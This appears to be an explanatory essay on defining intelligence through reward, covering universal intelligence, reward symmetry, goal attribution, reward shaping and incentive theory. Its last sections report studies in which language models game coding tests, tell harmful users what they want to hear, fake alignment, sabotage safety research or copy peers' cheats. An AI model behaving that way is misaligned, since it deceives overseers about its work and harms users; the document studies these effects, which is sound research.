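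Adding memory often solves the problem. If the cook's notes include what the starter was, the reward for the main course can depend on it. Memory also helps with some goals that involve risk. Suppose a player first receives $0 or $1 by chance and then chooses to receive either $0 or $1 more. A player who hates uncertainty enough will choose whichever amount they didn't receive first, so the total is always $1. This choice depends on the first amount, but that amount can be part of what the player currently observes.

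Legg and Hutter don't need this remedy, because the rewards in their environments can already depend on the whole history. An environment could give Bob a reward of 1/2 for his first move, 1/4 for his second and so on, and permanently stop rewarding him as soon as he turned. The results of Abel and colleagues are therefore more of a problem for ordinary reinforcement learning than for universal intelligence.

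Rewards cannot express some other goals, even if they can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the host wants the most enjoyable dinners possible but must not spend more than $100 on average. Menu A costs $100 and scores 6 for enjoyment, while menu B costs $140 and scores 9. The host chooses A, because B is over budget. Now suppose the host will toss a coin and serve menu C on tails, which costs $60 and scores 2. If the host plans to serve A on heads, the average cost is $80 and the average score is 4. With B on heads, the averages are $100 and 5.5, so the host now prefers B. This breaks the third condition, and no assignment of rewards to single evenings can reproduce the host's choices.

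A host might also care about what the cook would have done. If the fish was fresh, a cook who would have thrown out bad fish and a cook who would have served it make the same dinner, so a reward for what happened can't distinguish them. Abel and colleagues count a case like this as a task that reward can't express, while Bowling and colleagues rule it out by assuming that goals concern only what happens.

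It seems too strict to say that people with budgets or views about character don't have proper goals, even though saying so would save the reward hypothesis. But rewards can be used to measure intelligence without expressing every goal, as long as they cover a range of goals wide enough to show whether an agent can achieve things. Rewards that can depend on the whole history probably cover such a range.

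### Allowing negative rewards

Legg and Hutter's rewards run from 0 to 1, so the worst an agent can do is earn nothing. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the range to −1 to 1 and treats negative rewards as punishments. It includes only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward converges to a value between −1 and 1. An environment that alternated between rewards of 1 and −1 forever wouldn't qualify, because the running total would never converge.

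Every agent then has what Alexander and Hutter call a dual. The dual does whatever the original agent would do if every reward so far had the opposite sign. It therefore mistakes rewards for punishments and vice versa, and uses all the original's ingenuity to get punished. Every environment also has a dual, which behaves the same way except that all the rewards have the opposite sign.

A small example shows how the scores are related. An agent presses a button twice, choosing left or right each time. In the first environment, the left button gives 1/2 and the right gives −1/2. In the second, the values are reversed. The original agent presses left first, then presses left again if it was rewarded or right if it was punished.

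| Agent | Left 1/2, right −1/2 | Left −1/2, right 1/2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dual | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always presses left | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first environment, the dual presses left, treats its reward as a punishment, switches to the right button and ends with 0. In the second, it treats its punishment as a reward and presses left again, so it ends with −1.

The general proof works in the same way. When the dual agent meets the dual environment, everything happens as it would between the originals, with the same probabilities, except that each reward has the opposite sign. The expected total is therefore the negative of the original. Writing a bar for a dual, and using the fact that the dual of a dual is the original, Alexander and Hutter derive

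V(π̄, μ) = −V(π, μ̄)

So the dual agent's result in any environment is the negative of the original agent's result in the mirror-image environment. Adding up the dual's results over all environments thus gives the original's results with the opposite sign, in a different order. If each environment also has the same weight as its mirror image, the two scores are exact opposites:

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

The condition about weights requires a reference machine on which the shortest program for an environment is the same length as the shortest program for its dual, or K(μ) = K(μ̄). Given a suitable way of encoding histories, Alexander and Hutter can modify any universal machine to meet this condition. Every program on the modified machine starts with one of two keywords, which determines whether the rest of the program runs normally or with all rewards reversed. Legg and Veness had done much the same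 in their test by running each sampled program both ways.

Alexander and Hutter suggest symmetry as a partial answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what makes a good reference machine. Symmetry rules out a machine that makes every agent look intelligent by giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which every agent earns 1. But any universal machine has a symmetric version, so the condition can't settle which machine to use. A symmetric machine could still give most of the weight to a few odd environments and their mirror images.

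There is also an informal argument for symmetry. An agent could toss a coin before each environment, acting as the original agent on heads and as its dual on tails. Its score should be halfway between theirs. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual but makes no real difference, so the two should have the same score. It would be strange if an agent that was good at earning rewards scored the same as its dual, so the shared score should be 0. The scores of the original agent and its dual are then equally far from 0 on opposite sides.

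### Agents that ignore rewards

An agent that ignores rewards acts the same whatever their signs, so it is its own dual. Its score must equal its own negative, so it is 0. In the table, the agent that always presses left scores 0 because its good luck in one environment cancels its bad luck in the other.

This is a sensible score for an agent that blindly repeats one action. It seems less sensible for Deep Blue, which chose its moves based on the position on the board and ignored rewards. Every game that rewards checkmate has an equally weighted counterpart that punishes it, so on a symmetric machine Deep Blue scores exactly 0, the same as a program that does nothing. A defender of the measure can reply that Deep Blue had only one goal and couldn't learn another, which is why Legg and Hutter also ranked it low. The result would be harder to accept for an agent that could do almost anything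 but had settled goals of its own and ignored the tester's rewards.

### When a punishment is more than a smaller reward

A punishment may seem to be only a very small reward, because subtracting 1 from every reward turns a scale from 0 to 1 into a scale from −1 to 0 without changing which options are better.

Alexander and Hutter use a slot machine to show when subtracting a constant from every reward makes a difference. Suppose one lever pays $0.80 and another pays $0.30. After subtracting a dollar from each, the first lever loses $0.20 and the second loses $0.70. A player who has to keep playing should pull the first lever either way. But a player who can leave, and so get $0, should play with the original rewards and leave at once after the subtraction. Whether a reward is positive or negative therefore matters when the agent can end the game, because stopping gives it zero.

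If the signs are reversed instead, the lever that paid $0.80 loses $0.80 and the one that paid $0.30 loses only $0.30, so even a player who can't leave should switch levers. Alexander and Hutter define duals by reversing signs partly because this keeps the total reward within the limits. Subtracting 1 in every cycle of an endless game would make the total fall without limit.

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, may also change its behaviour when someone subtracts 1 from every reward, even though its designer gave it no way to leave. Alexander and Hutter mention that this may be because AIXI allows for the possibility that its interaction with the environment will end, which works like death. An agent that expects only punishments could then do better by dying.

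### The student who gets everything wrong

Suppose a student takes a true-false test with 20 questions and gets every one wrong. The chance of doing this by guessing is less than one in a million. If the examiner adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, the student scores −20, while a guesser scores 0 on average.

On one reading, the student did as badly as possible, because the test measures performance and someone who hires the student to answer questions will get wrong answers. Alexander and Hutter defend negative scores on this ground, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to earn large rewards on average, an agent that collects large punishments instead should have a negative score.

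The other reading is that the student is very able but was aiming at something else, or perhaps misunderstood which box meant "true". Getting every answer wrong on such a test is as hard as getting every answer right. Alexander and Hutter quote Socrates' claim in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who tries to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise one can lie every time.

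This reasoning depends on there being only two answers to each question. On a test with four options per question, a guesser has about a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 wrong, compared with less than one in a trillion of getting all 20 right. A student who wants to fail also needs to recognise only one wrong option each time. Likewise, almost anyone can deliberately lose at chess. But universal intelligence on a symmetric machine resembles the true-false test, because every environment has a mirror image that punishes what the original rewards. To get a very low score, an agent also has to win at chess in the environments that punish winning, which a clumsy agent can't do reliably.

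Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value, |Υ|, which ignores the minus sign, so that an agent and its dual count as equally intelligent. They think both measures are valid, since Υ measures performance and |Υ| measures the ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other. An agent known to have a negative score could be useful, because its owner could reverse the rewards. But it may be impossible to find out whether the score is negative. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine for which no program can always determine this, and leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids the problem.

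Taking the absolute value gives credit for only one alternative goal, being punished as much as possible. Suppose a second student knows all the answers but deliberately gives the right one to even-numbered questions and the wrong one to odd-numbered questions. This student still scores 0 and looks just like someone guessing. The same is true of a very capable agent whose goal has nothing to do with the rewards.

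### Paperclips and staples

The second student's problem is general. Two powerful machines could be equally good at planning, even if one wants to make as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples. Judging both by how many they make of either product would make one of them look stupid, which seems wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, no single goal can be a fair test for all agents.

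One proposed solution is to look at what the two machines would have in common. Both would need energy, materials and knowledge to make much of anything, and both might harness the power of stars. Such means are useful for almost any end, and people who study advanced AI call them convergent instrumental goals. On this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. Like Legg and Hutter's average over environments, the words "tends to" keep one piece of bad luck from counting against an able agent.

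This measure gives the two machines equal scores without considering what they want, but the scores still depend on goals in some cases. An impatient agent that wants a few paperclips today has little reason to gather resources, so it would score low however cleverly it made them. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score near zero even if it succeeded. An agent that liked building unusual structures might get undeserved credit if it stumbled on new physics and became powerful as a result.

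The proposal also works only for goals that take several steps. Someone who answers a single maths question has no use for extra energy or materials, but may still answer intelligently. The proposal also makes it hard again to separate intelligence from wealth, since a rich person already has many of the resources that others would have to acquire. Gathering useful resources from a modest start is good evidence of intelligence in an agent with large, long-term aims, but it is less convincing as a definition because intelligent agents can have small aims.

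### Who decides what the goal is

Another way to be fair to an agent is to judge it by its own goals, if an observer can work out what they are. Sutton, following Dennett, held that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer, as with the thermostat. Sutton's other example is a chess computer. A weak player does best to think of the computer as trying to checkmate the player's king, while its programmer may be able to predict its moves from the code, and so beat it, without thinking of it as having a goal.

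On this account, the computer has a goal from the player's point of view but perhaps not from the programmer's. Since Sutton also defines intelligence in terms of goals, the computer's intelligence seems to depend on the observer too. It would be odd if a machine became less intelligent whenever someone understood it better. Sutton accepts that intelligence has no absolute, yes-or-no definition and thinks it shouldn't have one.

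The goal might also belong to someone else. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that we should understand McCarthy's definition broadly, because a servant can pursue a master's goals intelligently. The failed dinner from the beginning is an example, because the host's standard applies to the cook's work whether or not the cook shares it.

If observers are free to choose the goal, however, anything can count as a success. Burning a roast is a success if the goal is to make charcoal, and even a rock succeeds if the goal is to stay still. The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows how to construct such a goal for any agent that always does the same thing in the same state. The agent receives a reward of 0 when it takes its usual action for that state and −1 otherwise, which makes its behaviour optimal whatever that behaviour is.

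This triviality objection threatens any definition of intelligence as success at one's own goals. One response is to ask what an agent does when something gets in its way. Sutton borrows an example from the psychologist William James, in which an air bubble rising through water stops for good when it meets an upturned jar, but a frog keeps trying different ways until it gets round. Knowing that the frog's goal is to reach the surface therefore helps an observer predict what it will do next. The reward recipe doesn't help with prediction, because an observer has to know the agent's behaviour before writing down the reward.

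In *Focus*, the blogger adamShimi (2020) tries to measure how far a system is pursuing a given goal, without requiring the system to be good at achieving it. For example, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was surely trying to win even though a later program, AlphaZero, beat it. The post proposes comparing a system's policy with the policies that reinforcement learning would produce for that goal, using various amounts of computing. The closer the match, the greater the system's focus on the goal. One reader pointed out that someone who wants sweet food may try an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. This would count against their focus, because a fully trained policy would already avoid the fruit.

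The triviality problem also comes up here, since any system has the highest possible focus on many goals. A robot that fetches bananas also fits the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". More generally, a system focused on a goal is at least as focused on any broader goal that includes it, so adamShimi suggests giving broad goals less weight. Another reader suggested testing the system in different environments. If there are no bananas and the robot ignores a chessboard where it could win in one move, it probably never had the broader goal.

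*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* applies similar tests to a system's internal workings. The part that represents the goal should be fairly compact, referring to it should help us explain the mechanism better, and the system should be able to reach the goal in many different environments. A rock and a list of everything an agent happens to do both fail these tests.

The tests make the triviality objection much less serious, but an observer still has to make some choices. Two goals can fit everything an agent has done so far and differ only in situations it has never met. The observer may then apply Occam's razor again and prefer the simpler goal, but which goal is simpler can depend on the language used to describe them.

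### Examples instead of goals

Supporters of Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) think that goals are the wrong standard for intelligence. They argue that what people want is too complicated to write down as a goal, and that people don't have fixed final goals. According to ACI, an intelligent agent handles new situations by following examples of the right thing to do, as a court decides a new case by following earlier ones.

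Suppose a cook has notes on fifty dinners that all went as they should, and tonight's guest doesn't eat meat. No earlier dinner matches this exactly, so the cook looks for the plan that best continues the series, which might mean lentils cooked with the same care and served at the same pace. In the formal version, A is the record of right actions and B is a possible continuation. The probability that B is right equals the probability that B follows A under Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that, like AIXI, favours simple explanations. Like universal intelligence, ACI therefore can't be computed exactly and depends on the reference machine.

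ACI's supporters think it has an advantage in handling extreme plans. An agent that maximises the number of good dinners might spend everything it could get on them. ACI would give that plan a low probability of being right, because the plan includes the spending and nothing like it appears in the fifty examples.

The theory still needs a standard, because someone has to decide which examples were right. For living things, its supporters point to evolution, since our ancestors all did well enough to have descendants. But survivors also do many useless or harmful things, so their survival doesn't show which of their actions were right. The theory may also undervalue improvement. If the fifty dinners were all decent but dull, the most likely continuation is another dull one, and a cook who served something much better would depart from the examples.

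In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton raised a related objection to language models, which learn largely from examples of human writing. He argued that reinforcement learning includes a definition of the right thing to do, so an agent can check what people have told it. In his view, language models have no such ground truth because they don't predict what will happen after they respond. Patel disagreed, saying that a model can predict a user's likely reply when asked. Developers now also train these models with rewards, so Sutton's objection applies mainly to learning from examples alone. It does apply to ACI, where the fifty dinners may lead the cook to serve lentils but can't show whether that was right. The cook learns this from the reaction of the host and guests, which works as a reward.

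## Reward and punishment as a response to success

Legg and Hutter use reward to define what counts as success. Outside theory, people mostly use it to change behaviour. For example, a host might praise a cook or dock the cook's pay in the hope of a better dinner next time. Such rewards should generally rise and fall with the cook's success. However, an agent sometimes succeeds more when its rewards depart from success, and tying rewards closely to a measure of success can make the agent less successful.

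### The case for rewarding success

An agent that learns only from reward has to compare the rewards of different actions to find out which are better. Suppose a cook makes soup with fresh stock on some evenings and with powder on others. If guests tip on 80% of the evenings with fresh stock and 30% of the evenings with powder, the cook has a reason to use fresh stock. If they tip on 80% of evenings either way, the cook can't learn from the tips which stock is better.

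Psychologists measure this kind of link by taking the probability of a result when the supposed cause is present and subtracting its probability when the cause is absent. *Causal illusions in the classroom* applies this measure, written Δp, to teachers judging whether a new method works. For the cook's tips, Δp is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The link doesn't have to be perfect, but a weak one takes longer to learn from. If Δp were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the cook would need roughly a hundred times as many evenings to notice the difference. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* reports an experiment in which one action led to a signal of punishment 10%, 20% or 40% of the time, depending on the group. The 143 participants avoided the action more when the link was stronger. But some people in this research kept choosing the punished action even after the experimenters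 explained why they were being punished, so a clear link doesn't guarantee that everybody learns.

A reward with no link to success can also lead to a false belief. *Illusions of causality* gives the example of touching wood to avoid misfortune. When people do this often, usually no misfortune follows, and they may believe that touching wood prevented it. Lucky successes can have a similar effect. In the coin-tossing experiments of *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people who had guessed more tosses correctly expected to guess more correctly in future.

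### Rewards along the way

Rewarding only the final success can leave a beginner with nothing to learn from. A robot waiter that moves at random may take hours to deliver its first plate, and until then it receives no reward. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice known as shaping, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and the program learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward for progress on every lap.

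Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount for one step of delay.

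Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and must go through a passage to reach the table, where it earns 10 and the task ends. It can also turn back from the passage to the kitchen. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 in the passage and 0 in the kitchen and at the table. Entering the passage then adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. A trip to the passage and back adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 in total, because the penalty comes one step later than the bonus and is discounted by γ.

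The table compares this with a bonus of 4.5 for entering the passage and no penalty for leaving it. Each figure is the total discounted reward starting from the kitchen.

| Route | No extra reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the table | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Back to the kitchen once, then to the table | 7.29 | 15.4 | 7.29 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |

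With the plain bonus, the robot does best by never delivering the plate. With the potential-based reward, going straight to the table is still best.

The same cancellation works for any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The last term vanishes because the final state has a potential of 0 or, in an endless task, because discounting shrinks it to 0. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

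Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use one safely. For instance, a bonus of 0.5 for entering the passage would do no harm, because going back and forth forever would earn only about 2.6. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work on robots that learn from reward has used simpler extra rewards that lack the guarantee.

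The potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still help by changing what the agent tries first. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common learning methods, they affect learning in the same way as using the potentials for the agent's starting estimates of how good each state is. The robot in effect starts with a high estimate of the passage's value.

These rewards don't track success at each step. The robot gets 4.5 for entering the passage, before anyone has been fed, and only 10 − 5 = 5 for delivering the plate. The rewards only need to keep the totals for complete routes in the right order.

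### Rewarding a limited agent for something else

The guarantee concerns the best policy, but an agent with a poor memory or little ability to plan may never find that policy. Its designer may then do better by rewarding it for something other than success. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) and *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) study how to choose the reward, which researchers call the optimal reward problem. The designer looks for the available reward that makes an agent with fixed limits do best at the designer's goal, and this need not be the reward that describes the goal.

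In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it, and can't remember which corridors it has just checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

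The obvious reward is 1 for each worm. The alternative that worked best gave 0.147 for having just eaten, plus up to 0.989 for doing something the bird had not done recently in that place. Sorg and colleagues ran each version 200 times, for 200,000 steps each time, and averaged the results.

| Agent | Worms per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
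| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 steps |
| Rewarded mostly for novelty | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

The bird whose reward exactly matched the designer's goal ate fewer than two worms per run, far fewer than a bird moving at random. It probably kept going back to the corridor where it had first found food, although the next worm is never there. The reward for novelty made up for the bird's lack of memory by sending it round all the corridors.

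Another experiment tested how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. The bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. At zero steps it moved at random whatever the reward, and at eight or more it could plan all the way to the food, so a different reward made no difference in either case. Between zero and eight steps, a different reward often helped a great deal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

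This is an exception to the rule that reward should follow success, but success still determines which reward the designer picks. Sorg and colleagues found the weights by simulating many birds in the same corridors and counting worms. A designer who can't run such trials would have to guess, and a bad guess might produce a bird that explores forever and never eats. Singh and colleagues apply the idea to animals, for which evolution may have solved a similar problem. Curiosity, for example, could have helped creatures with limited foresight survive, even though being curious is not the same as surviving. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) found in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* that programs in a team can also do better when each has its own reward instead of the team's.

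### Praise, blame and luck

Chance can mislead people who give rewards about whether the rewards work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once told Israeli air force instructors that praise teaches skills better than punishment does. One of the most experienced instructors objected that when he praised a cadet for a clean manoeuvre, the next attempt was usually worse, and when he shouted at a cadet for a bad one, the next was usually better. A psychology journal reprinted the story as *Quotation* (2012).

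The instructor's observations were correct, but they didn't support his conclusion. An unusually good landing is often partly luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next landing tends to be closer to the cadet's normal standard. Likewise, the landing after a very bad one is usually better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would happen even if the instructor said nothing.

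Suppose cadets' landings average 60 points, and half of the variation between landings comes from differences in skill and half from luck. After a landing of 80, the best prediction for the same cadet's next landing is 70. After a landing of 40, it is 50. If praise adds 3 points to the next landing and shouting takes 3 away, the instructor sees the praised cadet drop from 80 to 73 and the cadet who was shouted at rise from 40 to 47, which is the opposite of the true effects of praise and shouting.

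To find out what praise does, the instructor would have to compare equally good landings, some followed by praise and some by silence, which is the comparison behind Δp. Without it, everyday experience makes harshness seem effective. The blog post *Mean and Regressive* (2010) quotes Kahneman's remark that we are "statistically punished for rewarding others and rewarded for punishing them". The arithmetic shows only that the instructor's evidence can't settle the question, not that praise works better.

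Luck also matters when the reward is money. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the worker receives a fixed wage plus a share of measured output. In the simplest case the best share is

α = B / (1 + r × c × σ²)

B is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome for the worker, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. Suppose B is $1 and r × c × σ² is 1. The employer should then pay 50 cents per unit of measured output. With three times as much luck, the best rate would fall to 25 cents, because workers want compensation for the risk that bad luck will lower their pay. Pay should still rise with success, but less steeply when success is a less reliable sign of effort.

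### Paying for what is easy to measure

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect skills the tests don't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and preferred a fixed salary.

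Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the opponents can be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate. Suppose a cook has to attend to both flavour and punctuality, but the host can write only punctuality into the contract. The cook enjoys working up to eight hours a day and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The dinner is worth $100 × √(hours on flavour × hours on punctuality) to the host. For a fixed wage, the cook is willing to spend four hours on each, which makes the dinner worth $400. If the host adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on punctuality pays more than an hour spent on flavour. The cook may now work ten hours instead of eight, but will spend them all on punctuality, so the dinner will be worth nothing.

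The result is this extreme because the example assumes that the cook finds an hour on one task as hard as an hour on the other, and that a dinner with no attention to flavour is worthless. In the more general version, the effect of a bonus depends on how the tasks affect each other. Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills and a unit on creative thinking are each worth $1 to a school, and the test measures basic skills exactly. If each extra unit on basic skills takes half a unit away from creative thinking, the best bonus is 50 cents a unit. If it takes away more than a whole unit, the school should ideally pay teachers less for higher scores. But if teaching basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach, so that each extra unit on basic skills adds half a unit on creative thinking, the best bonus rises to $1.50.

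The theory fits some patterns in business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. In the fast-food industry, franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned branches typically receive no explicit bonus. A franchisee who damaged the branch's reputation to raise this month's sales would reduce the value of their own business, but a manager on a bonus would not. These patterns might have other causes, and they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

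One remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, for a fixed wage. Where that isn't possible, weak incentives may be best. According to tutor2u, an education website, teachers in Atlanta went to prison for fixing exam results after a 2001 law tied consequences to test scores. The site also quotes Holmström, who concluded after 25 years of work on the subject that within firms "high-powered financial incentives can be very dysfunctional".

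### Outcome, effort or decision

If results are partly luck and only partly measurable, the host might pay for effort instead. An employer who could measure every activity exactly could get as much of each as they wanted without exposing the worker to any risk, but would also have to know which activities were useful. A cook who spends nine hours on a stew that a better cook makes in three would earn three times as much, so paying for effort can reward the brute force that efficiency-based definitions of intelligence are meant to discount. Paying for effort makes more sense for beginners, whose practice may improve next year's dinners more than tonight's.

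Rewarding the quality of the decision removes luck more directly. A cook whose host had said that everyone ate meat would get full pay for the roast. But the judge must know what the cook knew, and outcome bias affects even judges who think results shouldn't count. The judge must also understand the reasons for a decision. Of the three cooks with the repaired oven, the one who burnt the roast had a good reason for adding half an hour, but a host who knew nothing about ovens would only see that the cook ignored the recipe. An agent rewarded for decisions its judge approves of has little reason to look for better ones that the judge wouldn't recognise.

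Rewarding outcomes avoids this problem, because a judge can recognise a good dinner without knowing how to cook one. It also gives the cook a reason to look for mistakes the host hasn't noticed, for example by asking the guests what they eat. Luck matters less when the reward depends on many results. If skill and luck each account for half the variation in single landings, skill accounts for 80% of the variation in cadets' averages over four landings and 90% over nine.

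A well-informed judge of a single risky choice should probably reward the decision, while someone who sees many results should usually reward their average. But averaging removes only luck, so if a test doesn't measure creativity, the average of a thousand scores won't either. AI developers face this problem on a large scale, since they reward programs for results on huge numbers of tasks and can't check each one by hand.

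### When a program earns its reward by cheating

When developers train a language model to write code, they often reward it for passing automatic tests. Passing usually means the code works, but a model can also pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, or by making the testing program stop before it checks anything. Getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage is called reward hacking.

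Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so an honest solution fails. On one set of these problems, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat.

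Approval is another reward that a model can earn without helping anyone. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rewarded 11 models for satisfying users simulated by another model. Half of these users wanted agreement even when it would harm them, such as an aspiring fashion model who hoped to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. Models learned to tell such users what they wanted to hear while giving others more sensible advice. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). So greater ability doesn't reliably protect against a bad reward, at least among these fairly small models.

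### What else the model learns

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might also become worse in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about possible hacks, either in prompts or through extra training documents, and then trained them with rewards on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to hack went on to pretend to accept their training goals, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to much broader misbehaviour.

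The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't appear. Jose and Stastny found the same with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. On a scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour, the models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. When the prompt instead described hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. So the same rewards for the same actions can have different effects, perhaps because a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to be the kind of agent that breaks rules.

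The timing of the explanation matters, however. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, before the models learned to hack. These models described hacking more favourably, but after learning to hack they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models trained without the documents.

Other attempts to reproduce the wider effect have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models. All four learned to hack when their prompts described the hacks, but average rates of misbehaviour in the four worst of these runs were only 4% to 6.4%. When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, the two that hacked averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came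 from one test, in which the model can increase its own influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One model did so in 65% of trials. But that model also misbehaved slightly more after training in which hacking was impossible, so hacking may explain only part of the increase.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to hack rewards had almost no wider effect on a model's behaviour. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of tasks without telling them about any hacks. The models discovered many, including replacing a basic system program with a dummy that always reports success. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misbehaviour stayed close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers then added instructions calling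 hacking a sign of a "broken, misaligned model". The models soon went back to hacking but still didn't misbehave in other ways, which is evidence against the idea that breaking an explicit rule is enough to cause wider misbehaviour.

They suggest that varied tasks may teach a model a collection of tricks instead of a general character, or that documents about hacking may lead it to associate hacking with malice. They also admit that longer or better training might have produced a different result. Earlier evidence was even weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of reward hacking and rates their evidence as consistent but weak. Together, the experiments give good reason to think that rewarding apparent success teaches models to cheat, but whether it makes them worse in general seems to depend on the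 model, the tasks and what the model has been told.

### Cheating by example

An agent may also respond to rewards that others receive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single working session of a model. Nobody trained the models during the experiments. The agents could only see other agents' work and, in most cases, whether an automatic check had accepted it.

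Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one incorrect test. Agents were not allowed to write code to fit the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Telling lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests raised cheating to 30 out of 68. In teams that weren't told this and had no earlier work to look at, 4 out of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

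Approval accounts for only part of the copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Withholding the reward helps but doesn't stop the copying, because a rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

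Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on anybody's work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, cheating reached 30% where honest agents kept quiet and 12% where they posted warnings. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% who copied an accepted one.

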